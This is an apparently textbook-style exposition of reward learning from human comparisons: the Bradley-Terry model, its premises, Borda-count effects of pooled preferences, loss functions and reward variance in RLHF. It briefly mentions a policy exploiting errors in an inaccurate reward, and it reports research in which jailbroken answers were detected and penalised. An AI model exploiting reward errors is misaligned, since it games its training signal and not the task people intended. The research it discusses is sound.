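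The problem appears in a small case where the model must use one strategy for three questions because it can't distinguish them. The figures below are invented, but the orders are the same as in their example.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z, if nearly as good as X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Z, if clearly worse than X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

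Z comes second on every question in both versions, so a person comparing answers would give the same judgements in each. But Z is the best strategy in one version and X in the other, so no algorithm that receives only the order can choose correctly in both. Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward here amounts to adding up how many rivals each strategy beats on each question. The totals are four for X, three for Z and two for Y, so the method picks X in both versions.

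Their main theorem generalises this to any pretrained model and any training algorithm. For each such pair, there is some set of utilities for which the best achievable result is better than the actual result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real tasks come close to it.

The theorem assumes that the comparisons are unlimited, free of mistakes, and available on request during training. The rate of mistakes is the only evidence comparisons give about the size of a difference in reward, so assuming there are none removes that evidence. Earlier theoretical work reached more favourable conclusions by assuming logistic noise instead. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi reply that mistakes may not track the strength of a preference, that a designer would need to know in advance how they do, and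 that even some noise models of the Bradley-Terry type don't help. For example, if an answer with reward a is preferred to one with reward b with probability a/(a + b), multiplying every reward for one question by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data don't show which questions have the most at stake. Under this model, the worst-case factor grows linearly with the number of strategies.

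*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a concrete example of the first of these replies. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the percentages are about the same, the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as about equally important. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to estimate a percentage. A reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs, but pooling doesn't show that the medical improvement matters more than the spelling one.

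To test how much this matters, labellers compared the answers of two models that differed on only three prompts, stated how much they would pay for each improvement, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on the comparisons alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts chose correctly 92% of the time and training on the comparisons 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when a labeller had no preference.

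The evidence is weaker for step-by-step reasoning. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest that backtracking, in which a model rechecks and revises its earlier steps, resembles strategy Z because it wastes a little effort on easy problems and corrects the answer on hard ones. For each of 50 questions, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro, in place of a human judge, choose between two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. It chose the one without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. But because both answers were always correct, the test covers only cases in which backtracking gained nothing. A judge who gave scores might also have marked down the answers with backtracking.

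A few scores can remove much of the worst-case loss. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a voting rule that keeps this loss within a constant factor, and the number of scores it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. The scores could, for example, flag especially bad answers, but they have to reflect the true utilities.

Even with a known logistic link, pooled percentages can hide which answer is better on average when the people who answer want different things, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer answer A by 1 unit of reward and choose it 73% of the time, while the other third prefer B by 3.2 units and choose A only 4% of the time. Overall, A is chosen 50% of the time, the same as if everyone were indifferent, although B is better by about 0.4 units on average.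 Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one can reveal the different types of people in the population, because it shows which choices the same person tends to make together.

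## The Bradley-Terry model and its premises

The Bradley-Terry model is the formula that turned the percentages in the last section into reward differences. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive it. Two of them, one from noisy impressions and one from a rule about choice, show most directly what a designer assumes by using the model.

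### The formula and two derivations

If item A has reward a and item B has reward b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ).

To apply this to clips, Christiano and colleagues put the total reward of each clip in place of a and b. If the reward model's numbers for the steps of the first clip add up to R and those for the second add up to S, then

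P(first over second) = eᴿ / (eᴿ + eˢ).

In the earlier example, the model's totals were 2.0 for the Walker's lurch and 2.5 for sitting down, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the lurch is 1/(1 + e⁰·⁵), or 38%. The totals contain no discount factor, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care when something happens in the clip.

The first derivation starts from noisy impressions. Suppose a person's impression of an item equals its true reward plus a random error, and the person prefers the item that makes the better impression. Economists call this a random utility model. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of an error below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). The chance that B's impression falls below x is then exp(−eᵇe⁻ˣ), and the density of A's impression at x is eᵃe⁻ˣ exp(−eᵃe⁻ˣ). A wins if its impression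 is x and B's is lower, so we multiply the two and integrate over every x:

P(A over B) = eᵃ ∫ e⁻ˣ exp(−(eᵃ + eᵇ)e⁻ˣ) dx.

The integral equals 1/(eᵃ + eᵇ), which gives the formula.

The Thurstone model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, has the same set-up but with normally distributed errors. Hamilton and colleagues give a rationale for each error distribution. If an impression results from many small stimuli and the person registers their average, the error is approximately normal. If the person registers only the strongest stimulus, the error is Gumbel for many common kinds of stimuli. Nobody can tell which of these happens when a contractor judges a robot's behaviour. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well.

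The second derivation starts from Luce's choice axiom rather than from assumptions about errors. Under this axiom, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, removing some options leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. Suppose people choosing among three clips pick A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Without C, they should still pick A twice as often as B, or about 67% of the time. In general, if π(A) is the chance that A is chosen from the full set, the chance that A is chosen over B is π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)). Defining the reward as the natural logarithm of π turns this into the Bradley-Terry formula.

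Using the formula to learn a reward from several people's choices between clips involves six premises:

1. One number is enough to describe how good a behaviour is.
2. Only the difference between the two numbers affects the choice.
3. The curve that turns a difference into a probability is logistic.
4. Mistakes die out as the difference grows.
5. A clip's worth is the sum of the rewards of its steps.
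6. Everyone who answers has the same reward in mind.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. With 100 comparisons of each pair, every answer wins 80 times against one of the other answers and 20 times against the other, which makes 100 wins in 200 comparisons.

Hamilton and colleagues show that the answers affect the Bradley-Terry fit only through these totals, and that at the best fit each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If A had the highest score, the model would predict that A wins more than half its comparisons, but A did not. The three scores must therefore be equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if people had answered by tossing coins.

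Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. Changing the Bradley-Terry model's noise distribution wouldn't let it fit these rates. If each answer has a value, however noisy, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true at the same time. Their probabilities can therefore add up to at most 200%, but here they add up to 240%. For the same reason, three camps of people with consistent but different rankings couldn't produce this cycle, since all three rates could reach at most 67% together. To reach 80%, people have to apply different standards to different pairs, for example by judging A against B on accuracy, B against C on clarity, and C against A on length.

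Equal scores are a reasonable summary of a cycle if the aim is to choose one of the three answers, since arguably none is best. But they discard the strong preferences within each pair, which optimisers that treat training as a game between policies can use. This matters more when strong cycles are common, which a designer can check by taking sets of three behaviours and having people compare every pair in each set.

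Scores can't reveal a cycle, because someone who grades three answers separately produces three numbers, and numbers always have an order. Comparison data can contradict the assumption that each answer is described by a single number. A network that takes both answers as input and outputs a probability could reproduce all three 80% rates, but an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm couldn't train on its output, because it needs a reward for each behaviour on its own.

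### Differences and the logistic curve

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two bad clips whose rewards differ by 1 are as hard to tell apart as two good clips with the same difference. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that, for language models, this requires the difference between the errors in judging two answers to follow the same distribution for every prompt and every pair of answers.

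Some pairs of clips are harder to compare than others, regardless of the difference in reward. If two clips are identical except that the robot stumbles in one, almost everyone will notice. If the robot hops in one clip and crawls in the other, people may hesitate even though the gap in quality is larger. This may also have affected the 2017 experiments, where the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level of the Atari game Qbert. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game may be confusing to judge.

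Sun and colleagues defend the Bradley-Terry model without assuming that it is true. A reward model only needs to rank answers correctly to find the best one, so distorting the differences between their scores does no harm. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency, and conclude from it that Bradley-Terry is one of several suitable choices.

But unequal difficulty can also change the order. Suppose clip A is slightly better than B, and both are better than C. B and C are nearly identical except for an obvious stumble in C, so people prefer B to C 99% of the time. A shows a different gait and is hard to compare with either, so people prefer it to B only 55% of the time and to C only 60%. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 115 times and B wins 144 times. The fit depends only on these totals, so it ranks B first, even though A wins most of its comparisons with both B and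 C. Even a correct order may not be enough when the agent must choose between a certain result and a gamble, as the last section showed.

The data can test the premises about differences and the logistic curve together, because the Bradley-Terry model implies that odds multiply. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and B to C at odds of 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C at odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the converse also holds, so the model follows if odds multiply for every three items. In the circular example, people prefer A to B and B to C at odds of 4 to 1, so the model implies that they prefer A to C at odds of 16 to 1, but they actually prefer C to A at odds of 4 to 1.

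This test requires many comparisons of the same few items. Public chatbot rankings have many such comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, in which each model appears over 26,000 times on average. Reward modelling for language models usually has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. The reward model instead pools information across similar responses. A designer can test how well the whole system predicts new choices, but a failure could come from either the pooling or the curve.

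One argument for the logistic curve doesn't involve psychology. Many sets of probabilities would make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Among these, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so they add as little as possible to the information in the win totals. This is a good reason to use the curve when nothing else is known about the people who answer, but it isn't evidence that they choose this way. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce doubted whether entropy was relevant to choice.

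### Mistakes that don't die out

The logistic and normal curves are hard to tell apart in the middle but differ at the extremes. Suppose we scale both so that a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the better clip. At a difference of 5, people pick the worse clip about once in 150 comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model and once in 1,000 under Thurstone's. At a difference of 10, the Bradley-Terry rate falls to once in 22,000.

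Real people don't become that reliable. A contractor who has already judged several hundred clips will sometimes press the wrong key or look away, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the probability of preferring the first clip becomes

0.05 + 0.9 × (the Bradley-Terry probability),

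which always lies between 5% and 95%.

Suppose the reward model correctly scores one clip 10 units higher than another, but the contractor picks the other. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, this answer has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so shrinking the difference can improve the fit a great deal. With the allowance for random answers, the probability is roughly 1 in 20, and shrinking the difference improves the fit very little.

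The allowance also changes what a given percentage implies about the reward.

| How often people pick the better clip | Reward difference, plain model | Reward difference, 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 4.49 |

At 95% the plain model gives a difference of 2.94, while with the allowance no finite difference is large enough. Choosing the wrong error rate therefore distorts the largest differences most. If people answer at random only 2% of the time, an allowance of 10% will exaggerate the difference between two clips when nearly everyone prefers the same one. Christiano and colleagues say that the adjustment helped in early experiments, but all six variants of their system that they later compared include it, so its contribution is unknown.

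People give careless answers when scoring as well as when comparing. These answers do more harm in comparisons, because a careless answer looks the same as a choice between two nearly equal options.

The formula also has no place for ties. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, so two ties have the same effect as one win for each side. This sensibly pulls the two totals together, but it treats someone who is sure that two clips are equal like someone who can't decide. An alternative is to assume that people say "tie" when their impressions of the clips differ by less than some threshold. With Gumbel errors and a threshold of 0.5, they would do so 24% of the time for equally good clips and 11% of the time for clips whose rewards differ by 2. Ties can be common when rewards are rare. In some Atari games, both clips often scored zero and the oracle declared a tie.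 Christiano and colleagues found that these answers still helped the reward model as long as there weren't too many of them.

### Is a clip worth the sum of its steps?

Suppose one clip shows a car racing towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In a second clip, the car starts out about to crash but swerves away with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a collision, so it has the lower total reward, but most people would probably prefer it.

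Knox and colleagues use this example to argue that people don't judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, or *partial return*. They propose that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best that was possible, which is the clip's *regret*. Let V(s) be the highest expected return an agent can get starting from state s. When actions have no random effects, the regret of a clip is

V(first state) − (total reward in the clip + V(last state)).

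In the regret model, the probability of preferring the first clip is the logistic function of the second clip's regret minus the first's. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two clips begin four steps from the goal and last two steps. The agent walks towards the goal in the first clip and ends six steps from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial return model predicts a 50% split. The first clip has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the second has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

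When actions have random effects, each step's regret is the best expected return from that state minus the expected return after the action taken. An optimal action then has no regret even if it turns out badly.

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judged by regret, unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips of a given length would reveal a reward with the same best policies as the true one, whether or not the answers contained mistakes. The proof works because clips in which every action is optimal have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show the best action in each state. They also prove that judgements by partial return can fail to reveal the best policy in three situations. The last section covered two of them, answers without mistakes and episodes of varying length. The third is when clips last a single step and the designer doesn't know the discount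 factor. The discount factor doesn't affect the total of one step, but it can change which policy is best.

In the earlier example of the safe action and the gamble, people who judge by regret will prefer whichever action is the better choice, whether the clip shows the gamble winning or losing, so their answers show which action is better. But judging this way is hard, because the person has to ignore the outcome on screen and know which decision was wise. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training and interface design influence which they do.

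The researchers tested the two models on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, using a task without randomness in which a delivery van moves on a 10 by 10 grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each ordinary move, depending on the road surface. Coins increased the reward and roadblocks reduced it. The participants first learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

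They measured how well each model predicted answers not used to fit it. The average logistic loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses mean that the models typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%, respectively. The regret model is clearly better, but it leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. In a separate check on pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

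Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from these preferences and computed the best policy for each reward. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always led to one, though the regret model's policy usually had a slightly higher return. The comparison favoured partial return in one respect, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help that model. Without those pairs, it produced policies worse than moving at random. On the other hand, the participants had been taught the task's rewards and could see the whole map, which made the van's prospects easier to judge than those of a falling robot.

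The regret model is computationally demanding because V depends on the reward, so the fitting procedure has to estimate the best possible behaviour for every candidate reward it tries. Knox and colleagues approximated this with a set of policies prepared in advance and a reward with only six weights. The procedure was slower than fitting partial returns, and its loss was unstable during training.

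If people judge by regret, a reward model of the 2017 kind can still fit their answers by summing over steps, because regret is also a sum over steps. Each step contributes what the agent lost by not taking the best action. The model will learn the negatives of these losses instead of the task's rewards. Over a whole trajectory, these negatives add up to the actual return minus the best possible one, so training on them favours the same policies as the task's rewards would, apart from the problem of the unknown constant. This may help to explain why adding up rewards has worked so well. The learned numbers would be less useful in a new environment, where different actions may be best.

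Knox and colleagues show that the two models make the same predictions whenever both behaviours start in the same state, run to the end and involve no random effects. Two complete answers from a language model to the same prompt meet these conditions.

Designers could also avoid the sum by showing single moments instead of clips. Christiano and colleagues tried this on the robot tasks and found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. They chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to length, because with shorter clips people spent much of their time working out what was going on.

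### When the judges want different things

Sun and colleagues interpret the Bradley-Terry model in a way that allows annotators to disagree. They assume that each annotator scores a response by adding a personal bias to a value that all annotators share, and always prefers the response with the higher score. The only randomness is in which annotator makes the comparison. If the biases are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, the pooled comparisons obey the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the fitted reward recovers the shared values despite the disagreement.

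Problems arise when disagreement is systematic. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Training the chatbot on a reward fitted to everyone's comparisons makes it mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts the poorer ones badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the user's income an example of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model.

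They prove that in such cases the fitted reward ranks the options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward function that can take any values. Borda count is also the name of a voting rule with well-known peculiarities.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%. The fitted reward therefore ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. Without C, A would come first. The fitted order of two answers can thus depend on which other answers the designer includes.

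The rule also lets annotators who care about the outcome gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claim to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A comes first with 60%.

If people rate each answer on its own instead of comparing pairs, and the designer fits the ratings by least squares, the fitted reward for each answer is the average of all its ratings. A small group with a lot at stake can then outweigh a nearly indifferent majority. However, the average is meaningful only if people use the rating scale in much the same way.

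In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much pooling can reduce average satisfaction. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which a number β multiplies the difference in utility, so a larger β means fewer mistakes. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

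If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. At β = 5, where people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, the best achievable average utility can be about 2.5 times what the method achieves. This happens because the logistic function flattens, so a strong preference adds little more to the pooled percentages than a moderate one. If the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with its utility, the percentages would track average utility and could be used to find the best answer. Enough repeated comparisons by one person would avoid this problem, because they would reveal that person's utilities up to a constant.

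Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for language models, fits one reward to everyone's comparisons and then optimises it. Gölz and colleagues describe that reward as the utility of a "mythical" user. They show that the distortion of RLHF is at least about β and at most a constant multiple of β². When training must keep the policy close to a reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently. A method that looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average has a distortion of about β/2 in all these settings.

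These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires an unlucky combination of utilities and reference policy. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 paper whose title is more favourable to RLHF, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy, distributional preference learning, that keeps the comparisons but changes the reward model. The model estimates a range of possible values for each answer instead of one number, and a wide range is a sign of hidden context. They tested it on data from the AI company Anthropic in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The method detected the conflict between the two goals. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, also set helpfulness against harmlessness. Penalising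 answers with a wide range of values made the reward model much less likely to prefer the jailbroken answers.

### Which premises comparisons require

None of the six premises is necessary. Comparisons without ties require only that the probabilities of preferring A to B and B to A add up to 100%, and a model of pairs can satisfy that without giving either item a reward.

The assumptions that each behaviour has a single numerical value and that this value is a sum over steps depend on the choice of optimiser. An algorithm that maximises reward needs one number for each behaviour, and if it learns step by step, it also needs to divide the judgement of a whole clip among the steps. A designer who collected scores for clips instead of comparisons would face the same problem, so the use of comparisons doesn't cause it.

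The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and that a logistic curve converts this difference into a probability. Both assumptions follow if odds multiply, meaning that the odds of preferring A to C equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C, as they do under Luce's axiom. Otherwise both are conventions, and Thurstone's normal curve would usually work as well. The choice of curve still matters more with comparisons than with scores, because scores give the size of a difference directly, while comparisons need a curve to infer it. The model also assumes, for convenience, that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference in reward grows. Adding a constant error rate removes this assumption.

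Pooling everyone's answers is also customary, but a designer who records who gave each answer can fit separate rewards for different people or groups, given enough data from each. Pooling assumes that everyone shares one reward. Of the model's premises, this is the one whose failure makes the choice between scores and comparisons matter most, because pooled scores still estimate an average, while pooled comparisons produce a Borda count that depends on which alternatives people saw.

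## The logistic loss and its substitutes

The Bradley-Terry model calculates the probability of each answer from known rewards, but a designer has people's answers and needs to find the rewards. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable.

### From the likelihood to the loss

Let d be the preferred clip's total reward minus the other clip's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the answer the person gave is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). For three answers with d equal to 2, 0 and −2, the probabilities are 88%, 50% and 12%. If the answers are independent, the probability of all three is the product, about 5%.

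With thousands of answers, the product becomes too small to compute with. Taking the logarithm turns it into a sum, and reversing the sign makes smaller values better. Each answer then adds

loss = −ln(1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two popular, mathematically equivalent ways of writing this loss for language models.

Training changes the rewards in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to d, which is −1/(1 + eᵈ). The size of this derivative is the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer.

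| Difference d | Probability of the actual answer | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |

A comparison the model already predicts well therefore has little effect, while one it gets badly wrong has up to about eight times as much. The weight never exceeds 1, however wrong the prediction.

The loss raises the preferred clip's total reward by this weight and lowers the other clip's by the same amount. If each reward were a separate parameter, the sum of the rewards would never change, so training would leave the unknown constant at its initial value.

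In a neural network, the size of the update also depends on how differently the network represents the two items. If the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of features, the update to that layer's weights is the gradient weight times the difference between the two items' features. Two answers that differ by one important word may have nearly identical features, and then the update is small even if the model ranks them wrongly. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) treats this as a bias of the loss and calls it representation distance bias.

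When people disagree about a pair, the updates balance at a finite difference in predicted reward. If 73 of 100 people prefer A to B, their answers increase the difference and the other 27 reduce it. The two effects cancel at a difference of about 1, where each of the 73 answers contributes a gradient of size 0.27 and each of the 27 contributes 0.73 (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73).

### Rewards that grow without limit

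If everyone prefers clip A to clip B, the logistic loss keeps falling as the difference between their rewards grows. Suppose the robot strides in clip A, shuffles in B and falls over in C, and every answer follows that order. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 give a total loss of 0.49 for one comparison of each pair. Doubling the rewards reduces the loss to 0.15, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to 0.00005. No set of rewards minimises the loss, because scaling up any set that follows the order reduces it further.

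Statisticians call such data *separable*, meaning that some reward function ranks every pair in the recorded order. Separable data are probably common. Language model datasets usually compare each answer only once, so most answers have a single win or a single loss. A sufficiently flexible network can fit all of these results, including the mistaken ones, and keep reducing the loss by enlarging the difference in reward within each pair.

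The growth is slow because the gradient weight shrinks as the difference increases. If training adjusted the two rewards directly, each further unit of difference would take about 2.7 times as long as the one before. But training can run for a long time. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues typically processed one comparison for every 10 of the agent's 50 million time steps. With 5,500 comparisons, that is roughly 900 passes over each.

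The problem shows up on comparisons held out of training. Suppose a model ranks 95% of these pairs correctly and predicts the same size of score difference for every pair. With the same rankings, its average loss is 0.20 if that difference is 3, 0.50 if it is 10 and 1.00 if it is 20. A loss of 1.00 is worse than the 0.69 from giving each option a probability of one half.

The 2017 system had several safeguards against this. Christiano and colleagues held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, for each reward model in the ensemble. They also used L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the network's squared weights, and adjusted the penalty during training to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio indicated that the model was fitting its training data too closely, so they increased the penalty. For Atari,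 they also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

A penalty makes the best-fitting reward finite, but it also determines how large that reward is. Suppose the only data are unanimous answers about one pair, and the penalty is 0.01 times the squared difference in reward between the two options. The loss for one answer plus the penalty is lowest at a difference of about 2.8. With a penalty a tenth as large, it is lowest at about 4.7, even though the person's preferences are the same.

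Allowing for 10% random answers doesn't prevent the growth, because a larger difference still reduces the loss, though only towards 0.05 instead of zero.

Christiano and colleagues normalised each reward model's output before averaging the ensemble, so that a model with unusually large outputs wouldn't dominate. For the robots, they set the standard deviation of the predicted rewards to 1. This keeps the policy optimiser's rewards on a steady scale, but it can't correct a model that overestimates some reward differences more than others.

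Later papers added other remedies. *HAF-RM* (2024) trains the reward model with an additional loss for generating text. Even a small share of this loss made training much faster, but the model overfitted sooner, so early stopping became necessary. Early stopping limits the reward differences, which grow with training time. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) instead changes the recorded answers after each pass through the data, using the model's predicted probabilities. If a definite win becomes an 80% chance of winning, the reward difference that minimises the loss is 1.4 instead of infinity. The aim is for rewards for rarely seen items to change little, while those for frequently compared items can still change a lot.

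Some designers set the scale by hand. In a Bradley-Terry baseline for robot control, *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) multiplies each trajectory's total reward by a constant before applying the logistic function. The constant is 0.5 for tasks with a robotic hand, 10 for swinging up a pole on a cart, and 3 for the rest.

### Is the right order enough?

If the size of reward differences depends so much on penalties and training time, a designer might prefer not to rely on it. Sun and colleagues consider order consistency sufficient, and it requires only that the rewards rank answers correctly.

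The true order is unknown, so a designer can only check a reward model against people's answers. Sun and colleagues assume that people are right at least half the time, and more often when the difference in quality is larger. They prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the answers must agree with most of the true order. The proof requires the model to disagree with fewer than 15% of the answers. This condition is strong because even a perfect ranking will disagree with a third of the answers if people answer wrongly a third of the time.

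Sun and colleagues propose a very simple loss for this purpose. They take each comparison apart, label the preferred answer "won" and the other "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one answer at a time. The reward is the classifier's logit, the logarithm of the odds that the answer won. If the two logits are w and l, a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss minimises

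ln(1 + e⁻ʷ) + ln(1 + eˡ).

Unlike the logistic loss on the difference, this loss depends on the level of the rewards. Logits of 1 and −1 give a loss of 0.63, while 6 and 4 give 4.02, although the difference is 2 in both cases. The classifier therefore sets the zero point of the reward at an answer that wins half its comparisons.

The drawback is that the classifier ignores which opponent each answer faced. Consider four answers A, B, C and D with true rewards of 3, 2, 0 and −2. People compare A with B 90 times, C with D 90 times, and B with C only 10 times. B usually loses to A and wins about 33% of its comparisons, while C usually beats D and wins about 80%. The classifier therefore ranks C above B, though people prefer B to C 88% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gets the order right because it accounts for the opponent. The classifier's error would disappear if people compared random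 pairs, so its suitability depends on the acquisition rule.

Sun and colleagues tested both losses in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They used an existing reward model in place of human judges and trained new reward models on its noisy comparisons. They then used each new model to pick the best of 500 answers and measured how much this raised the original model's score for the chosen answer.

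The classifiers generally did better. With 40,000 comparisons, Sun and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers from 5% to 38%. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were wrong, but their performance fell faster than the classifiers' as errors increased. At a fixed level of noise, the classifiers outperformed them for every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The simulated judges' mistakes followed a logistic curve, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so a wrong link function can't explain why the Bradley-Terry models did worse with noisy answers. Fitting the correct model to limited, noisy data may be harder than fitting a cruder one.

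### The same order at different speeds

Picking the best of 500 answers uses only the order of their reward scores. Policy-gradient training also uses the differences between the scores, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these differences can matter.

Suppose a language model answers a prompt with X or Y 49.5% of the time each, and with gibberish the remaining 1%. One reward model gives X, Y and gibberish rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Another gives them 1, 0.98 and −1. Both have the same range and rank the answers in the same order, so either would select X from a batch. In policy-gradient training, X initially gains on Y at a rate proportional to the difference between their rewards, so the language model starts out learning to prefer X fifty times more slowly with the second reward model.

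Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over the current policy's answers. It is 0.27 for the first reward model and 0.04 for the second. They prove that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds whether we measure progress by the learned reward or by the true one.

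Razin and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The second model speeds up training by giving a very high reward to one good answer. This is an extreme case, and they stress that accuracy is still desirable, because a policy trained for long on an inaccurate reward may exploit its errors.

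The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models on a common scale. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. Five of the six were trained with the logistic loss on different mixtures of answer pairs, and the sixth was made by compressing ArmoRM's rewards without changing their order.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Pairs from the initial policy ranked correctly |
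|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the initial policy | 0.630 | 66% |
| Learned, half the pairs from the initial policy | 0.555 | 64% |
| Learned, no pairs from the initial policy | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward led to much slower improvement than the less accurate learned ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward did better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

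After one pass, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on pairs from the initial policy, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, including the one built to be accurate but slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

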